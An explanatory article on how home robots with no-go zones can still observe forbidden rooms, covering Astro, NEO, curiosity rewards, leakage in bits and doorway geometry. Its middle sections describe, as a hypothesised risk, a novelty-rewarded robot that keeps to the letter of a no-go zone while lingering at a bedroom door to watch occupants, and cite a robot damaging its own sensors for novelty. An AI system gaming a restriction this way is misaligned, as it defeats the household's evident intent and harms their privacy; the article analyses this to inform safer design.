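# How exploring home robots can learn about rooms they are forbidden to enter

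## What does a no-go zone forbid, and what does it leave open?

A no-go zone is an area on a home robot's map that the robot's body may not enter. The owner usually draws it in a phone app, for example over a bedroom or a corner full of cables. On Amazon's Astro, a household robot with a screen and a camera on an extending periscope, these areas are called "out of bounds zones", and Amazon suggests drawing one over the bedroom. An owner who does this probably wants privacy there, but the zone only keeps the robot's body out, as a discontinued version of Astro shows.

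That version was Astro for Business, which Amazon shut down on September 25, 2024. Customers could subscribe to a service in which human guards took over the robot after an alarm, such as one for an unrecognised person or the sound of breaking glass, steered it around the premises and watched through its camera. According to *FAQs for Astro Secure and Virtual Security Guard* from Ring, Amazon's security-camera company, Astro could not enter an out-of-bounds zone, but the guards could use its camera to see into one and past the edge of the robot's map.

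Ring's fixed cameras have a different feature, the Privacy Zone, which lets an owner stop guards from monitoring part of the premises. Astro did not support it. Ring advised owners who had set up Privacy Zones to draw out-of-bounds zones over the same areas in the Astro app, so that the robot would not drive there. This restricted the robot's movement but not its camera's view, so a guard who parked the robot at the edge of such an area could have seen what the Privacy Zone blocked on the fixed camera.

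The example concerns people looking through a robot's camera, and it is not evidence that the robot sought out the view or inferred anything from it. The household Astro is also a separate product from the one in the example, and Ring lists it as still supported. In its privacy FAQ for the household model, Amazon describes the zones only as limits on where the robot may go. It doesn't mention whether the camera can see into them or any way to mask them in the image.

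### How the zone works

The household Astro first drives around the home and builds a map. According to Amazon's instructions, the owner then opens the map in the app, picks the out-of-bounds tool, draws the zones and saves them. Most robots that plan their own routes handle these zones in much the same way. The navigation software divides the map into small squares and gives each a penalty that is low for open floor, higher close to furniture and infinite for a wall. To route the robot from the kitchen to the charger, the software searches for the chain of squares with the lowest total penalty. Drawing a no-go zone gives every square inside it the same penalty as a wall, so no route runs through it.

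A no-go zone is an infinite number in a route planner, so unlike a wall, it doesn't block light or muffle sound. Let *x* be the robot's position, *Z* the zone, and *V*(*x*) the part of the home that the camera can see from *x*. The no-go zone requires only that *x* is never inside *Z*. Keeping the camera from seeing into the room would require the much stricter condition that *V*(*x*) and *Z* never overlap. A robot in the hallway outside a forbidden bedroom meets the first condition, but if the door is open, it fails the second because its camera can see inside.

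The owner also can't switch the sensors off near the zone, because the robot needs them to locate itself and so to detect where the zone begins. Astro has a button that cuts power to its microphones, cameras, and navigation and depth sensors, but Amazon notes that the robot cannot move once someone has pressed it. An owner who wants Astro to drive past the bedroom therefore has to leave its sensors on.

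Another way Amazon offers to keep a room out of bounds is to shut its door while Astro makes its first map, so that the room never appears on the map. The shut door also blocks Astro's view of the room, but leaving the room off the map doesn't stop Astro from seeing in once someone opens the door.

With a subscription, the household model of Astro can patrol the home on a route that leaves out the out-of-bounds zones. The owner can have it record a ten-second, 360-degree video of every room it visits. For each video, the robot picks a spot with a good view, raises its periscope and turns in place. If one of those spots faces the open door of an out-of-bounds bedroom, the video would show whatever part of the bedroom is in the line of sight, even though the robot stayed outside.

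### Vacuums and humanoids

iRobot's *What are Keep-Out Zones?* describes no-go zones for robot vacuums as rectangles that the owner adds to the map, ideal for pet bowls, clutter and places where the robot has trouble getting about. If a vacuum keeps getting stuck in one spot, the app recommends a zone there. A rule about where the robot's body can go is right for these purposes, because a water bowl is safe as long as the robot doesn't bump into it, whatever its sensors pick up from a metre away.

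Robot vacuums have since gained cameras. *What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, reports that several models it tested are claimed to recognise household objects using a camera and AI. People can now use a no-go rectangle, meant to keep a vacuum away from a pet bowl, as a privacy setting on a machine that photographs what is in front of it.

The gap is even wider with a humanoid. NEO, from the American company 1X, stands 5 feet 6 inches tall, and 1X's *NEO* lists two fisheye cameras, four microphones and a memory that keeps information to personalise the owner's experience. NEO will start with a few basic skills. For chores it has not learned, the owner can book a session with a "1X Expert", an employee who wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and guides it from a distance. Fortune (2025) reported that the robot did nothing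 autonomously in a test run with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter.

1X's own documents give little information about what NEO's privacy features cover. The launch post, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), describes how the robot uses what it sees and recalls past conversations, but does not mention no-go zones or blurring. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website and its dealings with customers and job applicants, but not what the robot's sensors collect.

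Press accounts of 1X's promises do not quite agree. The Robot Report wrote that 1X had promised zones the robot will never enter, and the ability to blur the faces of people it deals with. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes the zones as places the robot may not enter under remote control, which leaves unclear whether they also apply when it works alone. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, takes the broader reading that NEO does not enter a forbidden room at all, and so cannot clean a bathroom its owner has protected.

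All of these accounts describe the zone as a limit on where NEO walks, and none describes a limit on what its cameras may show from the corridor. Blurring hides only the people in the picture, and SMARTmania points out that letters on the table remain readable. Blurring may not protect the people much either, since a blurred figure on the bed still reveals that someone is in the bedroom.

Customers are still waiting for NEO. 1X (2026) announced in April that its California factory had begun full-scale production. The first robots were going to the company's own laboratory and to internal home testing, and the first customer shipments were planned for later in the year. Few people outside the company have been able to place NEO at the edge of a no-go zone and check what the operator sees.

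### Places, information and bits

A no-go zone is the usual form of a *location restriction*, a rule about where the robot may be. An *information restriction* is a rule about what the robot may observe, infer, keep or pass on, wherever it is. Ring's Privacy Zones are information restrictions, even though the owner defines them by area, because they limit what the guards can see.

An information restriction has to specify what it protects, and "the bedroom" is too vague. The *protected fact* is the specific fact the household wants to keep from the robot, such as whether someone is in the bedroom, who it is, or whether they are asleep. A *side channel* is any way the robot can learn a protected fact while obeying its location restriction. The term comes from cryptography, where an attacker may recover a secret key by timing a computer or measuring its power use, without breaking the cipher.

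An ordinary errand can open a side channel on any home robot with a camera, even without an attacker. In the patrol example, the robot follows its approved route, a door happens to be open, and the video goes to the storage that the owner chose. Nobody meant to spy, but the recording shows someone asleep.

This matters more for an *exploring robot*, which chooses some of its movements to observe or learn new things, and not only to finish a task. Astro explores when it maps a home or drives towards a noise to get a better look. A robot may also explore under a *novelty reward*, a score it computes for itself that rises when it observes something new, surprising or informative. Such a score can reward the robot for seeing exactly what a household would rather it didn't see.

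Side channels differ widely in how much they reveal. *Leakage* is the amount, in bits, by which the robot's observations reduce uncertainty about a protected fact. Suppose the fact is whether someone is in the bedroom right now, and yes and no are equally likely before the robot observes anything. The uncertainty is then 1 bit. If the robot's camera shows a person in the bedroom through the open door, that uncertainty is gone and the leakage is 1 bit. The leakage is zero if the camera shows only the kitchen clock, because yes and no are still equally likely.

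Most clues fall in between. When the probability of "yes" is *p*, the uncertainty in bits is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

and leakage is the uncertainty before the observation minus the average uncertainty after it. Say that a strip of light under the door points to the right answer nine times in ten, whether or not anyone is in. After a look at the door the probability of "yes" is either 0.9 or 0.1. Both leave an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits, so the light leaks about 0.53. A poorer clue, right three times in four, leaks only about 0.19.

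But weak clues add up. Three clues that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, together leak about 0.45 bits, nearly as much as the light under the door. Three glances at the same lamp would not count as three clues, because if one misled the robot, the others would too. A robot that stays in the house collects far more clues than a visitor who walks down the hallway once.

How much can leak also depends on what people already know. If everybody knows that the bedroom is occupied nine nights in ten, finding out whether it is occupied on a given night reveals only 0.47 bits on average. Bits also measure uncertainty rather than harm. Learning whether a teenager is in her room and learning whether she is pregnant could each reveal one bit, but no household would think the two leaks equally serious.

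### Who comes to know it

Saying only that the fact has reached "the robot" is too imprecise, because with a home robot, information could leak to at least four different people or things.

The nearest place a fact about a forbidden room can end up is the robot's own memory. 1X says that NEO's onboard computer handles perception and reasoning without heavy use of the cloud, and Amazon says that Astro processes the sensor data it uses for navigation on the device and does not send it to the cloud. Local processing limits what leaves the house, but it does not stop the robot from storing the fact or acting on it later in front of somebody else.

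Information can also leak to other people in the home. Astro's app can show when the robot last saw a person whose face is enrolled, and a user of the app can open a live view and send the robot to a chosen spot. People near the robot get a visible signal and a chance to cancel the stream, except when Astro is in Away mode or investigating an alarm. For a teenager with a curious parent, or someone with a controlling partner, this may well be the leak that matters most, and a promise never to send data to the manufacturer doesn't prevent it.

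A remote operator sees through the robot's cameras throughout a session. SMARTmania reports that 1X requires the owner to schedule each session and then let the operator in by voice or phone, and that the light rings at the robot's ears change colour while the operator is connected. The owner consents to the session, but other people in the house may not have.

The last candidate is the robot's maker. Astro sends map data to Amazon's cloud, though Amazon says the data contain no images. 1X uses data from real-world tasks to train NEO's AI. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X as saying that it does not build user profiles or sell the data, and that owners can opt out.

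Data sent to a robot's maker can spread further than anyone planned. SMARTmania reports that development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed testers' homes in 2020 to train its AI. The testers had agreed to the collection, but gig workers in Venezuela hired to label objects in the pictures shared some of them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the labelling firm called this a breach of contract.

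### What 15 households asked for

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet... but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, asked families to design a privacy-aware robot for themselves. They brought 36 people aged 3 to 67, from 15 American households, into a laboratory furnished like a living room, where a researcher steered a wheeled robot by remote control. Each household marked on its own floor plan where the robot could go, then talked through scenarios and proposed features. In one scenario, a woman dictates tomorrow's to-do list at her desk while the robot rolls along the hallway to collect the rubbish with its long-range microphones on.

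Almost all the households wanted to limit where and when the robot could operate. They also wanted personal profiles that other family members could not open, a guest mode for visitors, and data stored in the home or at least out of the manufacturer's reach. Almost all asked for physical controls such as an off button or a lens cover, and several people said they did not really believe a smart speaker had stopped listening until they unplugged it.

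Li and colleagues note that the most popular request, limits on rooms and hours, did not resolve the worry about a robot that waits just outside a restricted space and collects private data from there. Some participants had gone further on their own and proposed information restrictions. They suggested that the robot collect no data from afar about a "red" zone, or turn away from "yellow" ones. One child suggested that it not look at computer screens unless told to.

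The study cannot show how common such wishes are. It covered only 15 households, 14 of which included an adult with a four-year degree, and after one session of up to two hours, everyone was guessing what life with a robot would be like. Some participants also doubted they would put up with the work their own designs required. Several became more open to letting a robot into bedrooms and bathrooms once they imagined it cleaning there.

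Two participants in the sessions had different concerns, and both seem valid. One said that the less a robot could identify on its own, the more rooms he would be comfortable letting it into. He minded the information it could gather much more than where it went. The other, a mother, said that when she wants to be alone with a film, just having the robot in the same space is strange. A no-go zone would help her because it keeps the robot out of the room, which a lens cover doesn't do.

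## Why would a robot rewarded for novelty look into a room it may not enter?

After each action, the robot's software computes a novelty reward from the latest sensor readings, and the robot learns to choose actions that make the total reward as large as possible. The reward doesn't refer to bedrooms or the people in them. Whether it draws the robot to a bedroom door depends on what it measures. A few novelty rewards are based on the robot's location, but most are based on what it observes, and a robot can observe much of a room from outside.

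### What novelty rewards measure

The simplest novelty reward counts visits. If *N*(*s*) is the number of times the robot has been in state *s*, the reward is

*r* = 1 / √*N*(*s*).

The first visit to a state earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The important choice is what counts as a state. The reward depends on where the robot is if a state is a square on the floor plan, but on what the robot observes if a state is a camera image.

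Bigazzi (2023), in *Autonomous Embodied Agents*, a doctoral thesis on indoor robots, built both versions. His reward, which he calls impact, divides the change between two successive camera images by the square root of a count:

*r* = ‖*ψ*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *ψ*(*s*ₜ)‖ / √*N*(*s*ₜ₊₁).

Here *ψ* summarises an image as a list of numbers, and the bars denote the distance between two such lists. One version of the count divides the floor into a grid and records how often the robot has stood in each square, whichever way it was facing.

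In the image version, a plain count would treat every camera image as new, because no two are exactly alike. Bigazzi instead trains a neural network to estimate how probable each image is, given the images before it. He then measures how much that estimate rises after the network trains on the new image once. If the estimate doubles, the image counts as having been seen about once before, and if it rises by only 10%, about ten times.

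With the floor grid, each further step the robot spends at a bedroom door raises the count for that square and lowers the reward, whatever happens in the bedroom. Someone getting out of bed can raise the reward under the image count, because the view becomes new again. Small changes may not affect that count, since Bigazzi's network uses a shrunken greyscale copy of the image.

Another common reward is newly mapped area. The robot divides the floor into cells, all unknown at first, and marks each one as free or occupied once its sensors reach it. If *K*ₜ is the number of known cells at time *t*, the reward is

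*r*ₜ = *K*ₜ − *K*ₜ₋₁.

This reward is for observing cells, and a depth camera can map a cell from several metres away, so the robot can earn it without going there. Bigazzi's mapper also estimates the layout of floor that walls or furniture hide from the camera.

A third family of rewards uses prediction error. The robot carries a model that predicts what it will observe next, and the reward is the size of the model's mistake. The best-known example is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, rebuilt it as one of 20 rewards they gave to a simulated fruit fly, to find out which made it explore most like a real one. Their formula is

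*r*ₜ = (*η*/2) ‖*f*(*g*(*o*ₜ), *a*ₜ) − *g*(*o*ₜ₊₁)‖²,

where *o*ₜ is the observation, *a*ₜ the action, *g* a network that summarises observations, *f* a network that predicts the next summary, and *η* a scaling constant. While *g* is learning, another network tries to guess from two successive summaries which action came between them. This favours details that the robot's own actions affect. Changes with other causes, such as a sleeper rolling over, may partly drop out of the summary.

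Random Network Distillation also uses an error, but it doesn't predict the future. It takes a network *f* with fixed random weights and trains a second network, *f̂*, to copy its output:

*r*ₜ = ‖*f̂*(*o*ₜ) − *f*(*o*ₜ)‖².

The copy is good for the kinds of observation the robot has encountered often and poor for unfamiliar ones, so the error shows how unfamiliar an observation is.

Information gain is the amount by which an observation reduces the uncertainty in the robot's model of the world:

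*r* = *H*(model before the observation) − *H*(model after it).

Leakage is calculated by the same subtraction, but for a single protected fact. If the model includes whether someone is in the bedroom, seeing the strip of light under the door, which leaks 0.53 bits about that fact, gives the robot at least 0.53 bits of reward on average. The robot is therefore rewarded directly for reducing the household's privacy.

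Exact information gain is usually too hard to compute, so researchers approximate it. One method in Kutscher and colleagues' set, Disagreement, trains five models on different samples of the same experience and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. Another, Model-based Active Exploration, compares 32 models in a similar way. If the models' predictions of what comes next differ, the models will probably learn something from the observation.

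In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) compare adults, children and AI agents in a Minecraft-like game. They use a simpler estimate of information, scoring the total from taking an action *N* times in the same state as log(1 + *N*). In base 2, the first try adds 1 bit, the second 0.58 and the tenth 0.14. A state includes what the player is facing, so this count also depends on observation.

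Learning progress compares the current model with an older copy of itself:

*r*ₜ = *L*(old model) − *L*(current model),

where *L* is the error in predicting the latest observation. The robot earns a reward when its predictions are improving, and the number turns negative when they get worse. Kutscher and colleagues keep the old model as a moving average that trails behind the current one.

The rewards described here from Kutscher and colleagues' set all take the same input, which encodes what the fly sees and smells and how its body is moving, but not its position on a map. Only a reward based on counting visits to floor squares depends purely on where the robot is, and even Bigazzi's grid version multiplies the count's effect by the change in the camera image.

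### The zone limits movement, and the reward scores observation

A no-go zone and a novelty reward work on different parts of the robot's decision. When the robot chooses its next move:

1. The software lists the moves open to the robot and removes any that would put its body inside the zone *Z*.
2. For each position *x* it can still reach, it estimates what the sensors would pick up there. For a camera, that is the visible area *V*(*x*).
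3. It computes the expected reward from *V*(*x*).
4. It picks the move that leads to the highest total.

The zone has no effect after step 1. If part of the bedroom lies within *V*(*x*), step 3 counts anything new there just as it would in the kitchen. A trained robot may not go through these steps explicitly, but training has the same effect because it makes the robot more likely to repeat permitted moves that led to high rewards.

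Suppose a robot earns one point for each new 0.25-square-metre cell it maps, and has mapped the whole home except for one forbidden bedroom. The bedroom door is open, and from the threshold the robot's camera can see 9.6 square metres of the floor inside. It cannot see into the room from any other permitted spot. The robot can therefore earn about 38 points (9.6 / 0.25 = 38.4) by looking in from the threshold, and none anywhere else.

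Distance hardly changes this. Learning systems usually discount later rewards, often by 1% per step. Bigazzi's robot moves 25 centimetres at a time, so it would need 20 steps to reach a threshold five metres away. That would reduce the value of 38 points to about 31, which is still more than the zero the alternatives offer.

A no-go zone stops the robot from entering the room but leaves the reward for looking in from the threshold unchanged. Going in would have earned more, so with that option gone, the threshold is the best place left. Drawing the zone in an app doesn't change how the robot is scored, though a programmer could separately exclude the cells inside the zone from the reward.

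Other exploration methods also favour doorways. *3DGSNav* (2026) describes a robot that searches for objects with help from a model that handles both images and text. The model's instructions are to raise the priority of places at the doors of new rooms. In *Active Semantic Perception* (2025), a four-legged robot explored a six-room apartment for 55 minutes while a language model predicted what lay beyond the mapped area, using hallways and doors as strong cues. At one point the model predicted a bathroom off a hallway, and the robot found it a step later.

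In both designs, a door is valuable because the robot can usually go through it. Neither source tests what happens when a no-go zone lies behind the door. If the software keeps the door on its list of promising places, the robot has a reason to approach it but cannot finish exploring what is behind it.

### How long the pull lasts

In the worked example, once the robot has looked in, all 38 cells are known and returning to the threshold earns no more reward. Opening the door wider or moving a wardrobe might expose a few more cells, but a reward for mapped area explains one visit to the doorway better than repeated visits. A reward based on how often the robot has visited each floor square also fades as the robot returns.

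Rewards that depend on familiarity can last longer. The robot sees the kitchen hundreds of times, from every side, which gives its models plenty of training data. It sees the bedroom only from the doorway, and some parts of the room are never visible. If someone turns on a lamp or drags a chair into view, the robot sees something its models have had little chance to learn.

Bigazzi writes that rewards for curiosity and novelty tend to vanish over a long run, because the robot quickly learns how its surroundings look and behave. But he trained his robots in 3D scans of real buildings, where nobody moves around. An empty bedroom would probably become familiar too. In an occupied one, people get dressed, argue, fold laundry and go to sleep, and each new scene can raise the prediction error again. The robot's incentive to look would then be strongest when someone is in the room, which is also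 when the household has most reason to want privacy.

Researchers call an extreme case of this the noisy TV problem. *See, Hear, Explore* (Dean, Tulsiani and Gupta, 2020) describes a simulated environment containing a television that shows random pictures. An agent can never learn to predict the next picture, so if it is rewarded for prediction error, it keeps getting rewarded for staring at the screen. Lidayan and colleagues (2025) still listed fixation on random noise among the ways such rewards can harm exploration.

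A person in a bedroom is much less random than that television, but the robot still can't predict exactly when a sleeper will turn over. A robot rewarded simply for prediction error could keep being rewarded for watching the sleeper, night after night. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module might reduce the effect by ignoring some changes that the robot did not cause. Random Network Distillation would give less reward for the thousandth view of the same sleeper, because its reward depends only on how familiar the view is, but an unfamiliar visitor could raise the reward again.

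Rewarding learning progress is the usual solution to the noisy TV problem. If the old model's error on the random screen is 0.9 and the current model can do no better, the reward is zero, so the robot gains nothing by watching and moves on. Rewarding disagreement between several models has a similar advantage, because with enough data the models should all settle on the same forecast, even if it is only an average of the possible pictures.

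A household's habits, however, can be learned. Suppose the robot's error in predicting what happens in the bedroom falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as it learns when the occupant goes to bed and gets up. If the robot is rewarded for learning progress, it receives a reward of 0.2, and the rewards continue as long as its predictions improve. This may be worse for the household than a robot stuck in front of a television, because the rewards for watching the bedroom stop only after the robot has learned the occupant's routine.

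Information gain depends on what the robot's model is meant to represent. If the model represents only general patterns, such as the usual bedtime, the reward shrinks as the robot learns them. If it also represents whether someone is in the room now, the robot can't be sure from yesterday's look, so another look at the door can earn a reward every evening.

### Rewards that include sound

Dean and colleagues proposed their own answer to the noisy TV, and it brought sound into the reward. They train a network *D* that receives an image *v* and a sound *s* and estimates the probability that the two belong together. For practice it gets real pairs, along with false ones in which the sound comes from another moment. The agent then earns

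*r* = −log *D*(*v*, *s*)

for each real pair it encounters. A familiar pair, with *D* close to 1, earns almost nothing. With natural logarithms, a pair that the network finds doubtful (*D* = 0.5) earns 0.69 and one that it takes for false (*D* = 0.1) earns 2.3.

This approach handles some kinds of randomness well. Dean and colleagues give the example of a button that plays one of three sounds at random. An agent rewarded for wrong predictions will keep pressing it, because it can never reliably predict the next sound. Their network only has to learn that all three sounds can go with the button, and then the reward disappears.

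In tests on 12 Atari games, the method beat a prediction-error reward in eight and the Disagreement reward in nine. The next test used a simulated apartment with 211 positions, where one source played the same clip from a fixed spot and the simulator calculated how it would sound from everywhere else. The agent covered the whole apartment about three times faster than one using prediction error. Its coverage was about the same as Random Network Distillation's, but it visited the least-visited spots around eight times as often as the next-best method.

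The network that chose the agent's moves received only images. Only the reward used sound, but sound still changed where the agent went. So keeping audio from the part of a robot that picks its moves would not stop sound from influencing where the robot goes during training.

The apartment had no people in it and no forbidden rooms, so the experiment doesn't show that such a robot would linger outside a bedroom to listen. Results from two of the Atari games suggest different answers. In *Alien*, the agent learned that crossing the screen quickly produced a slightly delayed sound, which was hard for the network to match to the image, and it kept doing this continuously. Muffled voices behind a closed door might have the same effect, because nothing visible in the hallway explains them. But in *Q\*bert*, every jump makes the same sound, so the network soon learned the pairing and the reward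 faded. A robot might likewise learn to associate the hallway with voices, and would then get little reward for staying there.

Dean and colleagues raise a privacy concern, noting that combined sound and video may be hard to anonymise. They also note that it is difficult to predict what an agent will learn to do under this kind of reward. One of their examples is a robot that damages its own sensors to create new combinations of sight and sound.

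Other researchers have built related rewards. *Noisy Agents* (2020), which appeared in the same month, sorts sounds into groups and trains a network to predict which group will follow an action. Its focus on the results of the agent's own actions suits a robot that knocks objects together better than one that waits in a hallway. *Impact Makes a Sound and Sound Makes an Impact* (2022) adds sound to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module:

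*r*ₜ = *λ* *r*ₜ(sight and sound) + (1 − *λ*) *r*ₜ(prediction).

The reward has two terms. One grows when what the robot hears does not match what it sees, and the other is the module's usual prediction error. *λ* sets the balance between them, and setting it to zero removes the sound term.

### A curious robot in an office

The most detailed recent test of an exploring robot around people is in *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026). The robot learns who owns which objects so that it can respond to requests such as "Find my backpack". Nobody tells it who the owners are. It infers ownership by watching people pick up, use and carry things, so it needs to be where people are doing this.

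A part of the system called the curiosity agent decides where the robot goes. It is a language model that also accepts images, and it follows written instructions instead of learning from a numerical reward. At set intervals it checks whether the room has changed. If it expects people to handle objects there soon, or if the robot has only just arrived, the robot stays. If nothing is happening, the agent scores the other rooms on three signals:

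- how often the room has changed, or people have used objects there, in the past
- how long it has been since the last change in a room that usually changes often
- how old or sparse the robot's observations of the room are, which Huber and colleagues call staleness

Huber and colleagues tested the agent on 15 synthetic office logs, nine with six rooms and six with 24. Each covered three simulated working days in five-minute steps, and a change could be a person arriving, an object disappearing or someone starting a new activity. These are the averages for COOL and some of the strategies they compared it with:

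| Strategy | Moves between rooms | Changes seen | Changes seen per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random room | 182 | 65 | 0.36 |
| Stalest room | 182 | 66 | 0.36 |
| Each room in turn | 91 | 59 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 14 | 72 | 5.15 |
| COOL | 30 | 63 | 2.11 |

COOL observed 63 changes, no more than the others and about as many as a robot moving at random, but it needed only a sixth of the random robot's moves. It saves moves by sometimes staying put, but misses more changes as a result. When Huber and colleagues made the agent always leave for the top-scoring room, its moves rose from 30 to 105, and the changes it never observed fell from 400 to 107 per log.

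The Entropy strategy has the best ratio in the table because it kept the robot in one busy room and away from most of the building. It missed 818 changes per log, about twice as many as COOL. Huber and colleagues call this "trapping". It is a milder form of the noisy TV problem in which the unpredictable changes come from office workers instead of a television.

COOL avoids the trap mainly through its staleness signal. Without it, the robot made only 11 moves on average and entered 27% of the rooms, compared with 96% for the full system. The same signal could cause trouble in a home with a forbidden bedroom. If the bedroom stayed on the agent's list, the robot could never go in to refresh its observations, so the bedroom would tend to become the stalest room in the house. Taking it off the list would fix that, but would not stop the robot from recording what it saw through the door on its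 way past.

Such a record could be quite specific, because COOL uses its depth camera to give every person and object it detects a position on the map. A backpack the robot spotted from the hallway would get coordinates inside the bedroom, and if the robot had seen someone use the backpack before, the memory could link it to that person.

Huber and colleagues also compared the strategies with all of them using COOL's rule for when to stay in a room and when to leave. COOL's way of choosing the next room was then no longer the most accurate at detecting changes. They credit most of the system's advantage to the decision about when to leave. That decision depends partly on whether the agent expects people to do something with their belongings, so human activity is a large part of why the robot stays.

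They then put the agent on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in an office with a kitchen and three other rooms. Over 4.5 hours, with breaks for charging, Spot spent more time in rooms where it had observed people being active. This fits the simulations but is weak evidence on its own, because Huber and colleagues do not say how much more time it spent there, and a robot that spends more time in a room will also observe more activity there.

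Everyone the robot recorded had consented. COOL stores text and numerical summaries of images instead of the images, but Huber and colleagues asked for consent because those summaries can still identify a person. For shared spaces, they also recommend collecting less data, controlling who can see it and limiting how long it is kept. They did not test the robot with a room it was forbidden to enter.

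No published experiment appears to have placed a robot rewarded for novelty outside a forbidden room and measured how often it returns to the doorway or what it learns there. The argument that it would be drawn there is based on the reward formulas and on how similar agents behave around screens, sounds and busy offices. The closest test is in *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of social skills for household robots, but it concerns permission rather than curiosity. In one scene, the robot has to ask someone in a closed private room about dinner. It should knock and ask to come in, and if the person refuses, it should ask about dinner from the doorway.

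## How much of a forbidden room can be seen through doorways, windows and mirrors?

A robot in the corridor sees a wedge of the bedroom through an open door. The door frame sets the sides of the wedge, which widens towards the back of the room. Anyone can calculate its size from a few distances measured with a tape measure.

Take an empty bedroom 4 m by 4 m, with an open door 0.8 m wide in the middle of one wall. The robot is in the corridor, straight in front of the door, at a distance *d* from it. In the doorway the visible strip is as wide as the door, *w*. At a depth *y* inside the room its width is *w*(1 + *y*/*d*), because the lines of sight past the two sides of the frame keep spreading at the same rate. Adding up the strips as far as the back wall, at depth *D*, gives the visible floor:

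*A* = *w*(*D* + *D*²/2*d*).

From 1 m away, the robot can see 0.8 × (4 + 8) = 9.6 square metres, or 60% of the room. The earlier example, in which a robot earned 38 points for looking in, used the same figure, which implies that the robot stops 1 m short of the door.

| Distance from the door | Visible floor | Share of the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12.8 m² | 80% |
| 1 m | 9.6 m² | 60% |
| 2 m | 6.4 m² | 40% |
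| 3 m | 5.3 m² | 33% |
| 10 m | 3.8 m² | 24% |

The formula holds at distances of 1 m or more. At shorter distances, the wedge meets the side walls before it reaches the back, so the figure for 0.5 m needs a separate calculation. As the robot backs away, the wedge narrows towards a strip as wide as the door and as long as the room, which covers 3.2 square metres, or 20% of the room. An owner who extends the no-go zone down the corridor can therefore greatly reduce the view, but not below 20% while the robot still has a straight line to the door.

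### Driving past the door

A moving robot can combine what it sees from each position. Geometers study this as the watchman problem, which is to find a path from which a robot sees every point of a region. In *Online exploration outside a convex obstacle* (2018), Tiktinsky, Gul and colleagues count a point as visible from a path if an unblocked straight line joins it to at least one point on the path. Their obstacle blocks both the robot and its view, as a building would, but a no-go zone blocks only the robot, so the robot can see nearly everything inside from a path that never enters the zone.

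Suppose the robot drives along the corridor, 1 m from the bedroom wall, starting 2 m to the left of the door and finishing 2 m to the right. From the left it sees into the right-hand side of the room, and from the right into the left-hand side. If its camera can keep the door in view the whole way, it sees about 93% of the floor. It misses only a triangle on each side of the door, running 1.6 m along the wall and 0.67 m into the room. The robot could see this much on an ordinary trip to the kitchen, without a novelty reward or a stop at the doorway.

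Robots also look through openings for safety. In *Look before you sweep*, Goretkin, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2019) plan routes for robots that must sense that a space is clear before moving into it. They have in mind household robots that know where the walls are but may come across a toy or a chair. In one example, the robot has to enter one hallway and look through a narrow opening into another before it can safely go there. Such a planner would not need to check the floor of a forbidden bedroom, but a robot that carefully checks the corridor for toys will often have the bedroom's open door in view.

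### Furniture, lenses and pixels

Some features of real rooms and cameras change these figures much more than others. Wall thickness has little effect. With a wall 10 cm thick, the area visible from 1 m away shrinks from 9.6 to 9.0 square metres, and the total for the drive past drops by less than one percentage point.

Furniture matters more. A folding screen 1 m wide, placed across the robot's line of sight 1 m inside the room, hides 5.3 of the 9.6 square metres. A robot that drives past can see around both ends of the screen, so the total it sees falls only from 93% to 69%.

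How much a bed hides depends on the camera's height. A vacuum with a camera 10 cm off the floor can't see over a mattress whose top is at 50 cm, so it may miss the person lying there, although it could see their slippers under the bed. A humanoid's camera at 1.5 m can see the top of the mattress and whoever is on it, but little of the floor on the far side. If the far edge of the bed is 4 m away, the mattress hides the next 2 m of floor. Visible floor area is useful for comparing positions, but a robot that sees very little floor may still see who is in bed.

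The camera's field of view makes a large difference when the robot drives past. From 1 m in front of the door, the whole wedge spans 44 degrees, so a camera with a 90-degree field of view can capture all of it when pointed at the door. But if that camera faces straight ahead as the robot drives along the corridor, the robot sees only 2.3 square metres of the bedroom (15%) on the way out and 4.5 (28%) by the time it has come back. To reach 93%, it needs a camera that sees all round or turns towards the door, so a rule about camera direction could greatly reduce how much of the bedroom it sees.

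Image resolution affects what the robot can learn about the room. The back wall is 5 m from a robot 1 m outside the door, and at that distance a 90-degree image spans 10 m. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide, each pixel covers about 5 mm, and a face 15 cm across takes up about 29 pixels. In an image 128 pixels wide, the face takes up two pixels, which might show that someone is standing there but not who it is. The small print of a letter on the bedside table would be illegible in either image.

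A robot's depth map may also have a much shorter range than its colour camera. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman, 2020) maps only what lies within about 3 m, the range in which it describes modern depth sensors as reliable. With that limit, a robot 1 m outside the door would map only the first 2 m of the bedroom, or 3.2 square metres of visible floor. Its map could therefore look fairly harmless even though its video shows three times as much.

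### A mirror on the back wall

With a mirror 1 m wide in the middle of the back wall, the robot can see about 0.5 square metres more floor from 1 m outside the door, in two small triangles on either side of the doorway. For the robot driving past, the mirror raises the total it can see from 93% to about 96%.

That is a small area of floor, but someone might stand there to keep out of sight of the corridor. A mirror also shows the other side of things the robot can already see, such as the face of a person whose back is to the door. A mirror on an open wardrobe door may reveal more if its angle brings the bed into view.

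Mirrors can also corrupt the robot's map. Many robots measure distance with LiDAR, which sends out laser light and times its return. The sensor records the direction in which the light left and how long it took to return, but cannot detect that it bounced off a mirror. Suppose a laundry basket sits half a metre inside the bedroom, beside the door and out of direct view. The light reaches it via the mirror, so the software places the basket along the line of the original beam, 3.5 m behind the back wall. An object right next to the door frame would appear 4 m behind the wall, perhaps in the neighbour's flat.

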